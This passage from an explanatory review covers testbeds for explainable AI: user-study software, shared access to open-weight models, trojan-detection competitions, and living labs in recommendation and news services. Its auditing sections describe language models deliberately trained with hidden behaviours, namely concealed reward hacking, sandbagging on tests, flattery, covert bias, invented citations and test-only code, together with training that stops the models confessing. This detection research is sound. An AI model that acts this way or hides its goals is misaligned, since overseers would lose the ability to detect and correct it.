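According to Gunning's slides, the programme was to end with the developers delivering software toolkits and the psychologists delivering a computational model of explanation. The milestones and schedule don't include a standing panel of expert users, or an organisation to keep its task open to researchers after 2021. A laboratory with a new method in 2022 could perhaps reuse some of the code, but it couldn't enter its method in the same tests.

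The measures have lasted better. Robert Hoffman, whose essays with colleagues set out the IHMC team's approach, later published questionnaires on trust and on satisfaction with explanations, and researchers were still discussing them in 2025. But the team behind a later software project looked for a systematic benchmark that tested explanation methods with human users and concluded that none existed.

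### OpenHEXAI

That project is OpenHEXAI, a free software package for running user studies (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024). It includes seven public datasets on lending, criminal justice and education, two trained models for each dataset, and six feature attribution methods. A researcher picks a combination in a settings file. The software then creates a website that takes participants through consent, instructions, an attention check, 20 decisions and a closing survey, and it calculates the results. It also estimates how many participants a study needs and what they will cost. The package includes a checklist for recording choices that papers often leave out, such as who was excluded and what changed after the pilot.

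Ma and colleagues limited the package to cases where a person makes a decision with a model's help. They did so because the value of an explanation depends heavily on its purpose, and because these decisions can be scored as right or wrong.

They tested the package on 371 people, about 30 in each of 12 groups. Half the groups judged loan applicants from a German credit dataset, and half judged profiles of criminal defendants. Besides LIME and SHAP, the benchmark covered two methods based on gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a case. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual case.

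| What participants saw | Credit: accuracy | Credit: followed a wrong prediction | Credit: rejected a right prediction | Credit: trust in predictions (1–5) | Defendants: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49.7% | – | – | – | 53.3% |
| Data and prediction | 62.4% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 3.27 | 54.5% |
| With LIME | 60.2% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 3.57 | 58.0% |
| With SHAP | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 3.42 | 57.0% |
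| With SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 29.0% | 15.8% | 3.53 | 52.8% |
| With Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 16.8% | 9.5% | 2.90 | 56.8% |
| Model alone | 67.5% | – | – | – | 59.5% |

On the credit data, people shown SHAP or Integrated Gradients explanations were more accurate than both the unaided group and the model. People with SHAP were 13 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. About three quarters of that gain came from rejecting fewer of the model's correct predictions, and the rest from following fewer of its mistakes. On the defendant data, the same methods added only two or three points, and no group did as well as the model alone.

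The trust ratings are another reason not to rely on users' opinions. On the credit data, people who used Integrated Gradients gave it the lowest rating but had the second-highest accuracy. Those who used SmoothGrad gave it the second-highest rating, though they were the least accurate of the people who saw a prediction.

There are reasons to be cautious about the large gain from SHAP. The reported margins of error are about what we would get by treating all 600 or so decisions in a group as independent, but each person made 20 of them. A few careless or unusually careful people could shift the result for a group of 30, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. People with SHAP also averaged only 3.7 seconds per applicant (assuming the times are in seconds), which is hardly long enough to study an explanation.

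The credit model was also weak. Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.5% and an F1 score of 0.806. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. If they used the standard formula, these figures mean the model got almost none of the negative cases right and was nearly useless for telling good borrowers from bad.

The commentary also does not match the figures in places. Ma and colleagues write that SHAP led to the least over-reliance on the credit data, but in the figures Integrated Gradients did. They also write that LIME made credit decisions fairer than the prediction alone did, but both of their fairness measures got worse with LIME.

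OpenHEXAI provides most of what a team needs to run a study, and another team could repeat this one at modest cost. However, it doesn't provide participants who do the job being studied. It includes instructions for recruiting on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and its cases are old public records. It handles only data in tables so far, so it can't yet test explanations of images or text.

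### WebXAII and iSee

WebXAII supplies less but fits more kinds of study. Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebXAII* that researchers usually build a new interface for each study and rarely share it, which makes the study harder to repeat. Their free software lets a researcher use a configuration file to describe the whole procedure, from the login page and instructions to the decisions, feedback and final questionnaire. Different groups of participants can get different versions, and a study can run over several sessions. The file also records exactly what participants saw, and another team could reuse it.

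WebXAII displays predictions and explanations as text or images that the researcher has prepared in advance, and doesn't run a model itself. It can therefore show the output of almost any tool, including future ones, but participants can't ask follow-up questions or change an input. This limitation matters more now that explanations can take the form of a conversation. The researcher also has to supply the task and data and recruit the participants.

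Leguy and colleagues used the software to rebuild the procedure of a published study, in order to show that the software works. This is a good test of its flexibility, but it doesn't test whether the original findings would replicate.

Leguy and colleagues contrast WebXAII with ARDAS, a simulation of an industrial hydraulic system. In ARDAS, an operator watches readings and decides what to do, with suggestions from a model and explanations of those suggestions. ARDAS is closer to a real job than WebXAII is, but its code isn't available online, and Leguy and colleagues think many researchers would find a single industrial process too narrow.

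iSee, by contrast, is a catalogue of explanation experiences. Its records of what earlier users needed and received could help a researcher decide which tools are worth testing, but the tests would still need participants.

### The dispute over standard protocols

Shared software makes it easier to repeat a study. In spring 2025, twenty researchers spent four days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, discussing the separate question of whether researchers should all run the same kind of study.

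Standard protocols would make it easier to compare results, which is now very hard. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), includes Timo Speith's review of 160 publications, which together proposed nearly 250 properties to measure. Some of these are the same property under different names. "Understanding" may mean that people say they understand a model or that they pass a test on it, and two studies that use the word differently can't confirm or contradict each other. Nava Tintarev told the seminar that few studies in the field have been replicated.

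The case against a single scoreboard is that a good explanation for one purpose may be a bad one for another. Somebody auditing a model needs explanations that describe it accurately and cover as many cases as possible. The seminar considered decision accuracy and reliance irrelevant to an auditor, although they matter most to a nurse who uses the model to make decisions. An engineer repairing a model needs explanations that lead to a better model, whether or not end users like them. A single scoreboard would have to favour one of these people. The OpenHEXAI results also support this argument, since SHAP's large advantage on the credit data mostly disappeared on the defendant data, even with the same software and the same kind of task.

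The seminar's answer was to standardise the vocabulary and the steps of an experiment, but not the task or the score. The report defines each criterion and says whether it describes the model or the person, and whether it can be observed or has to be asked about. Researchers then choose the criteria that suit their purpose. Three groups worked through examples:

- **Improving a model:** medical experts correct a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. Some experts see explanations and others don't. The main question is how much better the model is after retraining on their corrections.
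- **Checking for fairness:** job applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs such as unions look at a system that screens candidates, and say how fair it seems from their position.
- **Supporting a decision:** nurses choose which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. They decide alone, then see the AI's ranking, with or without an explanation, and can change their minds.

The nursing example is the best of the three. Nurses commit to a decision before they see the ranking, so researchers can tell when the AI improved a decision and when it made one worse. Its designers also suggest using cases written for medical training, so no real patient would be at risk. However, nurses on a ward may look at the ranking first, and having to decide beforehand could make them more critical of it than usual.

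The tumour example has a more serious problem. Participants would see 20 images, and the model would get only three wrong because participants might stop trusting it if it made more mistakes. The group leaves open whether to tell them that the model is 95% accurate, although it would be right on only 85% of these images. An unrealistic error rate could change how people use the model, and misleading them about it would make the results even harder to apply to a clinic.

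A compromise like the seminar's seems right for a shared testbed. Tools tested on the same host's task need the same protocol and measure of success for their results to be comparable. Different hosts can use different measures, as long as everyone defines terms the same way. DARPA's difficulties suggest that it is better to choose a task and then invite tools that fit it than to fund a wide range of tools and then look for a task.

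None of this solves the problem of recruitment. The group working on hiring wanted a reasonably large sample of applicants, job-centre staff, managers and watchdogs, and asked how researchers would get access to them. It suggested paying people on Prolific to play applicants, but thought hiring managers would be harder to imitate. Software can calculate how many managers a study needs, but researchers still have to find employers willing to let them take part.

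## Shared access to language models and models with planted flaws

Before recruiting participants, a researcher who wants to look inside a large language model needs its weights and enough hardware to run it. Several services now provide shared access to both, at least for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Other researchers have deliberately trained faults or hidden behaviours into models and released the models so that anyone can check whether a tool finds these planted flaws.

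### Why researchers share a model

A language model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), as Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF*. A research group has to split a model that size across several machines and adapt its experiment to that setup. Many groups study smaller models instead. In a sample of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%. Small models are also easier to analyse, so the difficulty of running large ones probably isn't the only reason.

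The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models running so many researchers can use them at once. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it. Researchers reach the models through NNsight, a free programming library.

### What happens to an experiment

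Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. If a researcher forces those neurons to a high value while the model reads "The truth is the", the model reverses its meaning and continues with a word such as "lie". On NDIF, the experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop, in the usual style of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The code names the three neurons, sets their value and asks to keep the model's output.
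2. NNsight doesn't run the code yet. It records the operations as a graph, which lists each operation and the place in the model where it reads or changes a value.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF with the prompt.
4. NDIF already has the model loaded. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine holds a slice of it and receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the prompt, and NDIF carries out the researcher's operations at the points the graph specifies. The changes apply only to this request.
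6. NDIF sends back the values the researcher asked to keep.

NDIF runs a recorded list of operations, so researchers can share a single copy of the model without interfering with each other's experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at the AI company Anthropic that lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate, expensive copy.

NDIF also saves time by running experiments on the servers that host the model. Petals, an earlier sharing service, has to send a model's intermediate values to the researcher's computer to be changed and then back. NDIF was much faster for experiments that change these values. It was also faster than loading a model onto the researcher's own cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

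### The European pilot

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany built a European version on the same software. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The group advertised by email and on Discord and received 29 applications. They admitted 16 researchers from seven countries, all of whom had experience in interpretability and needed more computing power than they had.

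Participants chose their own experiments. The two most popular techniques were activation patching and the logit lens. In activation patching, a researcher copies intermediate values from one run of the model into another to see which parts of the model change the answer. The logit lens converts the values from a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Others trained probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain particular information. One tutorial dealt with gender bias in a model's output, but the pilot didn't give participants a common problem, so it couldn't compare tools.

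Participants who gave feedback rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and 4.0 for intuitiveness. About half estimated that it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more. All of them wanted to keep their access. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback but don't say how many. If half, a third and one person make up the whole group, there were six respondents, so the ratings probably leave out most of the 16 participants. People who had given up on the service may also have been less likely to respond.

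Participants complained that downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes and that experiments sometimes stopped partway through when the server failed. They also wanted newer small models and the ability to switch between models during a session. This was difficult because the server had eight GPUs and its three main models needed one, two and five of them, so adding another meant removing one. The software also couldn't put two models on the same GPU, even when there was memory to spare.

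Demand was also uneven, with few requests in May but more than 700 on one day in the final week. A testbed used by several groups with the same deadline would need enough capacity for the busiest days.

The team also tried a university supercomputer, which had more powerful chips but gave each job a fixed time limit. This setup suits a long calculation better than a service that must be ready whenever a researcher sends a request.

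### Who gets access

eDIF selected its users by application. It required an affiliation in Europe, a focus on research into model internals, and an experiment that its hardware could run. At the end of the pilot, the universities undertook to keep the server open to selected pilot users, and they were negotiating for faster hardware. They also planned quotas so that no single team could take over the machines.

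NDIF has no such selection. In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* offered a free access key to anyone who registered and described its models as "open for public use". For some models, researchers also need the developer's permission, which they request through Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. The models listed on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* range from 6 billion parameters to the 405 billion of Llama 3.1, and include an image generator. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models on demand.

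It is less clear whether researchers outside the United States can use the service. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a service for US researchers. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for an independent library that connects to NDIF, says access is limited to users in the United States. The sign-up page doesn't mention this restriction. A European group should check whether it can get access before planning a study around the service.

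Neuronpedia is the easiest to use because its website requires no coding. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 as a catalogue of the neurons in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It now mostly shows features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into parts people can interpret. Visitors can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most strongly, and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change.

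Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that outside researchers used to depend on the site's small team to build support for each new method. Since March 2025, they have been able to write the code themselves and submit it for inclusion, or run a private copy of the site with their own model and data. In one such collaboration, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic published software that draws a partial map of the steps a model took to reach an answer, and Neuronpedia hosts the interactive version.

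Neuronpedia listed 11 models in March 2025 and lists about 40 in 2026, including recent ones from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Lin reported in *Introducing* (2026) that the site has moved to new software that runs large models much faster, so it can host bigger models and accept more requests from each user.

All of these services can offer only models whose weights the host has. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer the same kind of access to a private model without revealing its weights, but the company would have to be willing. Sending confidential data to a shared server is a problem, as it was in DARPA's plan, but a hospital could install the software on its own machines because the code for NDIF and Neuronpedia is free. The Ansbach group set up a working service as part of a student project by following NDIF's public instructions.

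### A competition on image classifiers

A shared model lets researchers try out a tool, but it isn't enough to show whether the tool's output is right. Planted flaws help researchers check this. The first to be widely used were trojans, which make a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. Researchers planted them in image classifiers and other models.

Most early contests involved only detecting trojans in models or removing them. The largest was TrojAI, run by the US standards agency NIST, with 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). The competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, instead tested whether interpretability tools could help people identify a trojan's trigger.

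It reused a network from an earlier benchmark by Stephen Casper and others, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). The network had 12 published trojans of three types:

- **Patch trojans** respond to a small image pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- **Style trojans** respond to the look of the whole picture, such as a texture like wood grain.
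- **Natural-feature trojans** respond to an ordinary object. A fork in the photograph made the network answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

The network also had four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. In one, entrants produced ten pictures or captions for each published trojan, and 100 crowd workers used them to choose the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method in the earlier benchmark had reached 49%, and one of the new entries exceeded that score.

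In the other challenge, entrants had to identify the four secret triggers by any method. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. Style trojans in the published set remained hard for people to identify, even though they were among the most reliable, working between 82% and 100% of the time.

### Auditing games

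In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and other teams investigate the model without being told what the behaviour is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an early example. The model had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and was trained further to conceal this objective. Three of the four investigating teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

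That is encouraging, but four teams and one model aren't enough to establish which tools work best. The level of access can also affect the result. In another game, investigators had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and those who could only send prompts and read the replies couldn't do it.

Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because suitable investigators are scarce and can't play again with a different tool once they know the answer. Later researchers replaced them with an AI agent, which can start each game with no memory of the last, and AuditBench applies this approach to many more models.

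### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The team made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

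They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To make the models less likely to reveal the behaviour, they trained all of them on evasive answers and also penalised some for answers that gave it away. The penalty made the behaviour harder to detect.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (roughly pieces of words), it submitted ten guesses. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 attempts per tool, far more than human investigators could manage.

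| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the suspect continue a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the suspect write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Supplies the first words of the suspect's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | – | 34.5–35.0% |
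| Petri | Provides 50 conversations from an automated test of the suspect | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all. Without it, the agent made little use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Tools that examined the model's internals gave mixed results. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Honesty steering did the most harm, partly because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time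 investigating.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but did well in one case. By chatting, the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded eight times. But it succeeded 15 times on the same model using text completion or prefilling with a helper. The team had used this model while developing the tools, so this example may overstate how well they all work.

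In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passes the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, which gave the agent a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool reveals the right evidence but doesn't help the investigator. Evaluating only the tool's output would not have revealed the problem.

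The scoring also has weaknesses. An agent gets full credit for one right guess even if it also makes nine wrong ones, and in a real investigation each wrong guess would take time to check. It also gets no credit for finding a real fault that the base model already had.

### What a planted flaw offers a tester

Mistakes in these tests do little harm because nobody relies on the models. AuditBench's models play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and a wrong guess at worst lowers a score. The organisers don't need patients' or customers' records, and they can give outsiders the model, the data and the scoring method. The main precaution is to keep the flawed models out of real products.

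A planted flaw also gives testers a known cause to check explanations against, which the fraud experiments lacked. Feedzai knew which payments were fraudulent, so it could tell whether an analyst's decision was correct. But it had no independent record of why the model gave each payment its score, so it couldn't tell which of three conflicting explanations was right. In the SaTML competition, the organisers had trained the network to answer "cicada" when shown a fork, so they knew a tool that pointed to a spoon was wrong, even if its pictures looked convincing.

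### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A tool that finds planted flaws may fail on natural ones. Brief training on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, easily readable part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually and is spread more widely.

Some tools may also detect how a flaw was planted more than the flaw itself. Text completion with a helper found over 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents. Because those models had learned from plain text, prompting them to continue plain text could easily bring out what they had learned. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

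The SaTML results have a similar problem. Both methods that identified all four secret triggers compare the flawed network with a clean one. That is a sensible way to find a trojan, but an engineer looking for a natural fault usually has no clean copy of the model.

Casper and colleagues concede that not all natural bugs resemble trojans and defend their test as "a basic sanity check". If a tool can't find a planted fault, there is less reason to trust it to find faults that nobody has described. This is a good argument for using planted flaws to reject weak tools, although a failure isn't conclusive, because a tool designed to detect widespread changes might miss a narrow one. The argument gives much less reason to trust the tools that pass.

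AuditBench responds to the objection by planting flaws in several ways. This exposed tools that worked only on the easier models, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a natural flaw. But all four versions of each behaviour come from brief additional training of an existing model, and the main results use only one, Llama 3.3 70B. The variety therefore does more to address the complaint that planted flaws are too easy than the complaint that they differ in kind from natural ones.

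Researchers could also try the tools on real faults, which Casper and colleagues name as a next step. They could start with the faults that AuditBench's base model already had. Somebody would have to confirm each one by hand, so scoring would be slower and less certain than with planted flaws. Planted flaws seem best suited to screening tools before experts try them, just as simulated users could screen them in the fraud studies.

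### Whose performance the tests measure

None of these projects studied people using a model in their ordinary work outside AI research. eDIF chose its participants for their expertise in interpretability, and AuditBench's investigator is a program. The SaTML crowd workers came closest to ordinary users, but they were doing a proxy task, answering a multiple-choice question about somebody else's network.

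Results from an agent are especially hard to apply to people. AuditBench's agent often ignored a useful tool, even though it had no other cases waiting and kept investigating until it used up its allowance. People such as the fraud analysts have less time, so extra help that makes an agent use a tool more often could slow them down.

Their questions differ too. An auditor wants to know what is wrong with a model in general, while a doctor wants to know whether it is right about a particular patient. A tool that reveals a hidden bias in half of all attempts could be valuable to the auditor without helping the doctor judge the model's answer about that patient.

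Planting a flaw could still be useful in a test with professionals. A lender could train a known flaw into a spare copy of its credit model, give loan officers past applications to review, and measure how many noticed the flaw with and without an explanation. The researchers would know the right answer, and the test would not affect any applicants.

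## Recommendation and search services opened to researchers

Recommendation and search services, unlike models with planted flaws, have everyday users who come to find a film, a toy or a news story. A poor suggestion usually wastes a few minutes of their time, or at worst the price of a cinema ticket. Some of these services let academics experiment on the live site. Researchers call a service a living lab when outside teams can supply part of what its users see.

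### Explanations on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free film recommender that GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, has run for decades. Users rate films they have seen. To predict how much a user will like a new film, the classic version uses ratings from other users with similar tastes, called neighbours.

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reports the best-known explanation experiments on MovieLens. The researchers asked 78 users to imagine they had a free evening and enough money for a cinema ticket. Each user saw 21 film recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to go and see the film.

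A simple bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, middling and bad scored highest, with an average of 5.25. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right in the past averaged 5.19. Recommendations with no added information averaged about 4.5, and several explanations scored lower than that, including a complicated graph of the neighbours' ratings.

These scores measure how persuasive the explanations were. A past success rate doesn't explain why the system chose this film, yet it scored higher than almost every explanation that did. Because nobody went to see a film, the experiment couldn't show which explanations led people to films they enjoyed.

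In a second experiment with 210 users of the live site, Herlocker and colleagues gave some of them explanations and later asked about films they had seen. The explanations had no clear effect on how well people chose, but 86% of the users who had them and answered the final survey wanted to keep them. The fraud analysts also felt better about their decisions when they had explanations, but their decisions were no better.

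*Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) explains film recommendations using the tags that MovieLens users attach to films, such as "quirky". The explanations combine estimates of tag relevance (how well a tag describes the film) and tag preference (how much the user likes films with that tag). MovieLens users compared several displays and said how well each one explained the recommendation and helped them judge the film. The display that showed both estimates and listed the most relevant tags first did best. These questions come closer to testing usefulness than asking who would buy a ticket, but they still rely on users' opinions.

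In an experiment summarised in lecture slides from the University of Michigan, Cosley and colleagues randomly raised, lowered or left alone the predicted film ratings that users saw. The users' own ratings shifted in the same direction. A misleading prediction can therefore produce ratings that seem to confirm it, and those ratings go back into the recommender.

MovieLens meets most of the requirements for a testbed except openness. According to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, GroupLens and its collaborators run most of the experiments, and an outside team can't simply plug in its own recommender.

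### How living labs work in search

Two campaigns opened search engines to outside teams. Living Labs for Information Retrieval (LL4IR) was part of CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns, and its first hosts included a Hungarian toy shop. OpenSearch followed at TREC, a similar American series, and used search engines for academic papers. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The site chose queries that visitors typed often. It gave researchers those queries and the items that could appear in the results.
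2. Each team put the items in order and uploaded its ranking to a shared server.
3. When a visitor typed one of the queries, the site fetched a team's ranking and mixed it with its own.
4. The site recorded the visitor's clicks and returned them to the team, which could then revise its ranking.

To take part, a site needed enough repeated queries to produce useful results, the right to share its items, and some programming time. It also had to let outside researchers influence what its customers saw. Mixing the researchers' rankings with the site's own limited the damage a bad entry could do, because the site's ranking still supplied about half the list.

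Because the test used only frequent queries, teams could prepare their rankings in advance and didn't need a fast server. But it left out rare queries, which search engines probably handle worst.

### An example of interleaving

Interleaving is a technique for mixing two rankings. Suppose a visitor to the toy shop searches for "train". The shop's ranking would be a wooden train, a model railway, train tracks and a toy bus. The researchers' ranking would be the model railway, a train puzzle, the wooden train and the tracks.

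In a common version, the two sides take turns like captains picking teams. A coin toss decides who picks first in each round, and each side picks its highest-ranked item that isn't already on the list. If the researchers win the first toss and the shop wins the second, the visitor sees this:

| Position | Item | Picked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model railway | Researchers |
| 2 | Wooden train | Shop |
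| 3 | Train tracks | Shop |
| 4 | Train puzzle | Researchers |

A visitor who clicks the model railway and the puzzle gives the researchers a 2–0 win. A visitor who clicks only the wooden train gives the shop a win, and one click for each side is a tie. The visitor doesn't know which side picked which product.

Suppose that 100 visitors click on something, and the researchers' ranking wins 45 times, loses 35 times and ties 20 times. Leaving out ties, it has won 56% of the contests, but two equally good rankings would produce a gap at least this large by chance about three times in ten. With ten times as many visitors and the same proportions, that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

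Interleaving needs less traffic than showing each ranking to a separate group, because every visitor compares both rankings. People vary widely in how often they click, and this matters less when the same person sees both rankings.

The method doesn't transfer directly to explanations, because two tools that explain the same ranking don't produce two rankings to mix. A site could randomly choose which tool explains each item on the list, but then an attractive explanation for one item could draw clicks away from nearby items. Giving each visitor explanations from only one tool would probably be safer, but it requires more visitors.

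### Why access didn't last

NewsREEL, a more demanding CLEF campaign, ran its live task from 2014 to 2017. Teams connected their systems to a platform run by plista, a company that supplied recommendations to news websites. When a reader opened a page, plista could pass the request to a team, which had to return suggestions almost immediately. *News Recommenders*, an account by a team that took part in 2014, lists the speed of algorithms, the difficulty of tracking users and the constant turnover of articles among the challenges. Such deadlines would also be hard to meet with a tool that writes a new explanation for each reader.

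*A Stream-based Resource for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Recommender Algorithms* describes how teams could test their algorithms on recorded traffic before going live. But the live task depended on plista's platform and the evaluation campaign around it. When the CLEF editions ended, NewsREEL moved to another evaluation series that used only recorded data, and researchers lost access to live readers.

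Companies can give researchers access to large audiences, though often only briefly. For a 2017 competition, the professional network XING invited only the 25 teams that had done best in an offline round, which used recorded data, to send job recommendations to its users. Eighteen teams did so, and their recommendations reached more than 900,000 people. The teams lost access when the competition ended.

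Smaller services have sometimes lasted longer. Mr. DLib recommended academic papers inside the reference manager JabRef and let outside partners connect their own systems. It delivered more than 1.8 million recommendations in its first 16 months as a living lab. STELLA, a free software package for living labs, was still in use in 2026 at GESIS Search, a German search service for the social sciences. Anyone can install STELLA, but researchers need GESIS's agreement to reach its visitors.

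arXivDigest, which sends scientists recommendations of new papers, is the closest of these to a testbed for interpretability. Its designers built it for explainable recommendation, so a competing system can submit a reason along with each paper. Readers can give explicit feedback, which is more informative than a click. Its audience is narrow, but scientists may be unusually good at noticing when the stated reason for recommending a paper is wrong.

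### POPROX

Most academics have no service of their own to run experiments on. According to a grant summary published by Boise State University, companies now conduct almost all experiments on long-term users of recommender systems and rarely make the results public. Some researchers turn to volunteer communities such as Wikipedia, or negotiate with commercial social networks. Five American universities instead built POPROX (Platform for OPen Recommendation and Online eXperimentation), a news service for research, with a grant of about $2 million from the National Science Foundation.

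POPROX has been live since January 2025. Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?* invites volunteers to sign up for a free newsletter without ads. Subscribers get ten Associated Press stories selected for them each morning and a short survey on Fridays. They consent to research when they join, so outside teams don't have to recruit them again for each experiment.

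Burke, Konstan and Ekstrand (2024), in *Conducting Recommender Systems User Studies Using POPROX*, set out the five stages of an experiment:

1. **Intake:** the team develops its idea, and POPROX assesses whether it suits the platform.
2. **Specification:** the team settles the technical details and the conditions it will compare. It must also get approval from the ethics board at its own institution.
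3. **Testing:** the team writes its recommendation code and prepares it to run on the platform.
4. **Operation:** the experiment goes live, and the team gets continuous feedback on how its system is working.
5. **Closeout:** the team receives the data and the standard measurements.

Every team also signs an agreement that protects readers' privacy and intellectual property. POPROX has had its own ethics review, and in an early poster it promised templates to help researchers with theirs.

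The outside team has to write its recommender and run it on its own computers, but it does not have to license news, run a newsletter or find readers. A daily email also gives the team time to prepare, unlike NewsREEL's live requests. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for choosing email.

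By mid-2026, POPROX was working but still limited. *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* reports that access is mainly for researchers in the United States and that the experimental designs are fairly simple. The project's team hopes to eventually have about 10,000 subscribers, but the number of active readers doesn't seem to be public.

### A test of explanations on POPROX

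One POPROX experiment rewrote news headlines and summaries to show why a story might interest a particular reader, which is close to explaining the recommendation. *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly divided 120 readers into three groups of 40 for five weeks in May and June 2025. The first group got stories matched to the topics they usually read. The second got a selection that also balanced domestic and world news. The third got the balanced selection, and a language model rewrote some of the headlines and summaries.

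The system rewrote only stories that the balancing had added to the newsletter. If a reader had already clicked on a closely related story, the language model mentioned the connection. For example, it rewrote a headline about Google's antitrust trial in America to mention the company's setback in a European case that the reader had followed. Otherwise, the model tried to link the story to the reader's favourite topics. For one reader, it recast a report on Jupiter's auroras as one about technological advances in space imaging.

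The balanced selection changed what people read, but adding rewritten previews had no measurable effect on the balance of their reading or on the total number of clicks. Within the group that got rewrites, the odds of a click were 42% higher for stories linked to an earlier article than for stories with no rewrite. That raises the chance of a click from about 4% to between 5% and 6%.

One problem with treating this as a success for explanations is that the system didn't choose at random which stories to link. It could link a story only when the reader had clicked on something similar, and people may click more on stories they are already following, whatever the headline says. Sun and colleagues controlled for interest in broad topics such as politics, but not for interest in a single court case. Randomly withholding half of the possible rewrites would have separated the effect of the headline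 from that of existing interest.

The other problem is more serious for interpretability. The newsletter included these stories to balance domestic and world news, but the previews gave readers a different reason, a connection to their reading history. That history did affect the ranking, so the connection had some relevance, but the language model found it after the recommender had chosen the stories, without examining how the recommender worked. The previews are therefore better described as personalised advertising for the stories, although Sun and colleagues describe them as explaining the "why" behind a recommendation and suggest that they make the algorithm more transparent.

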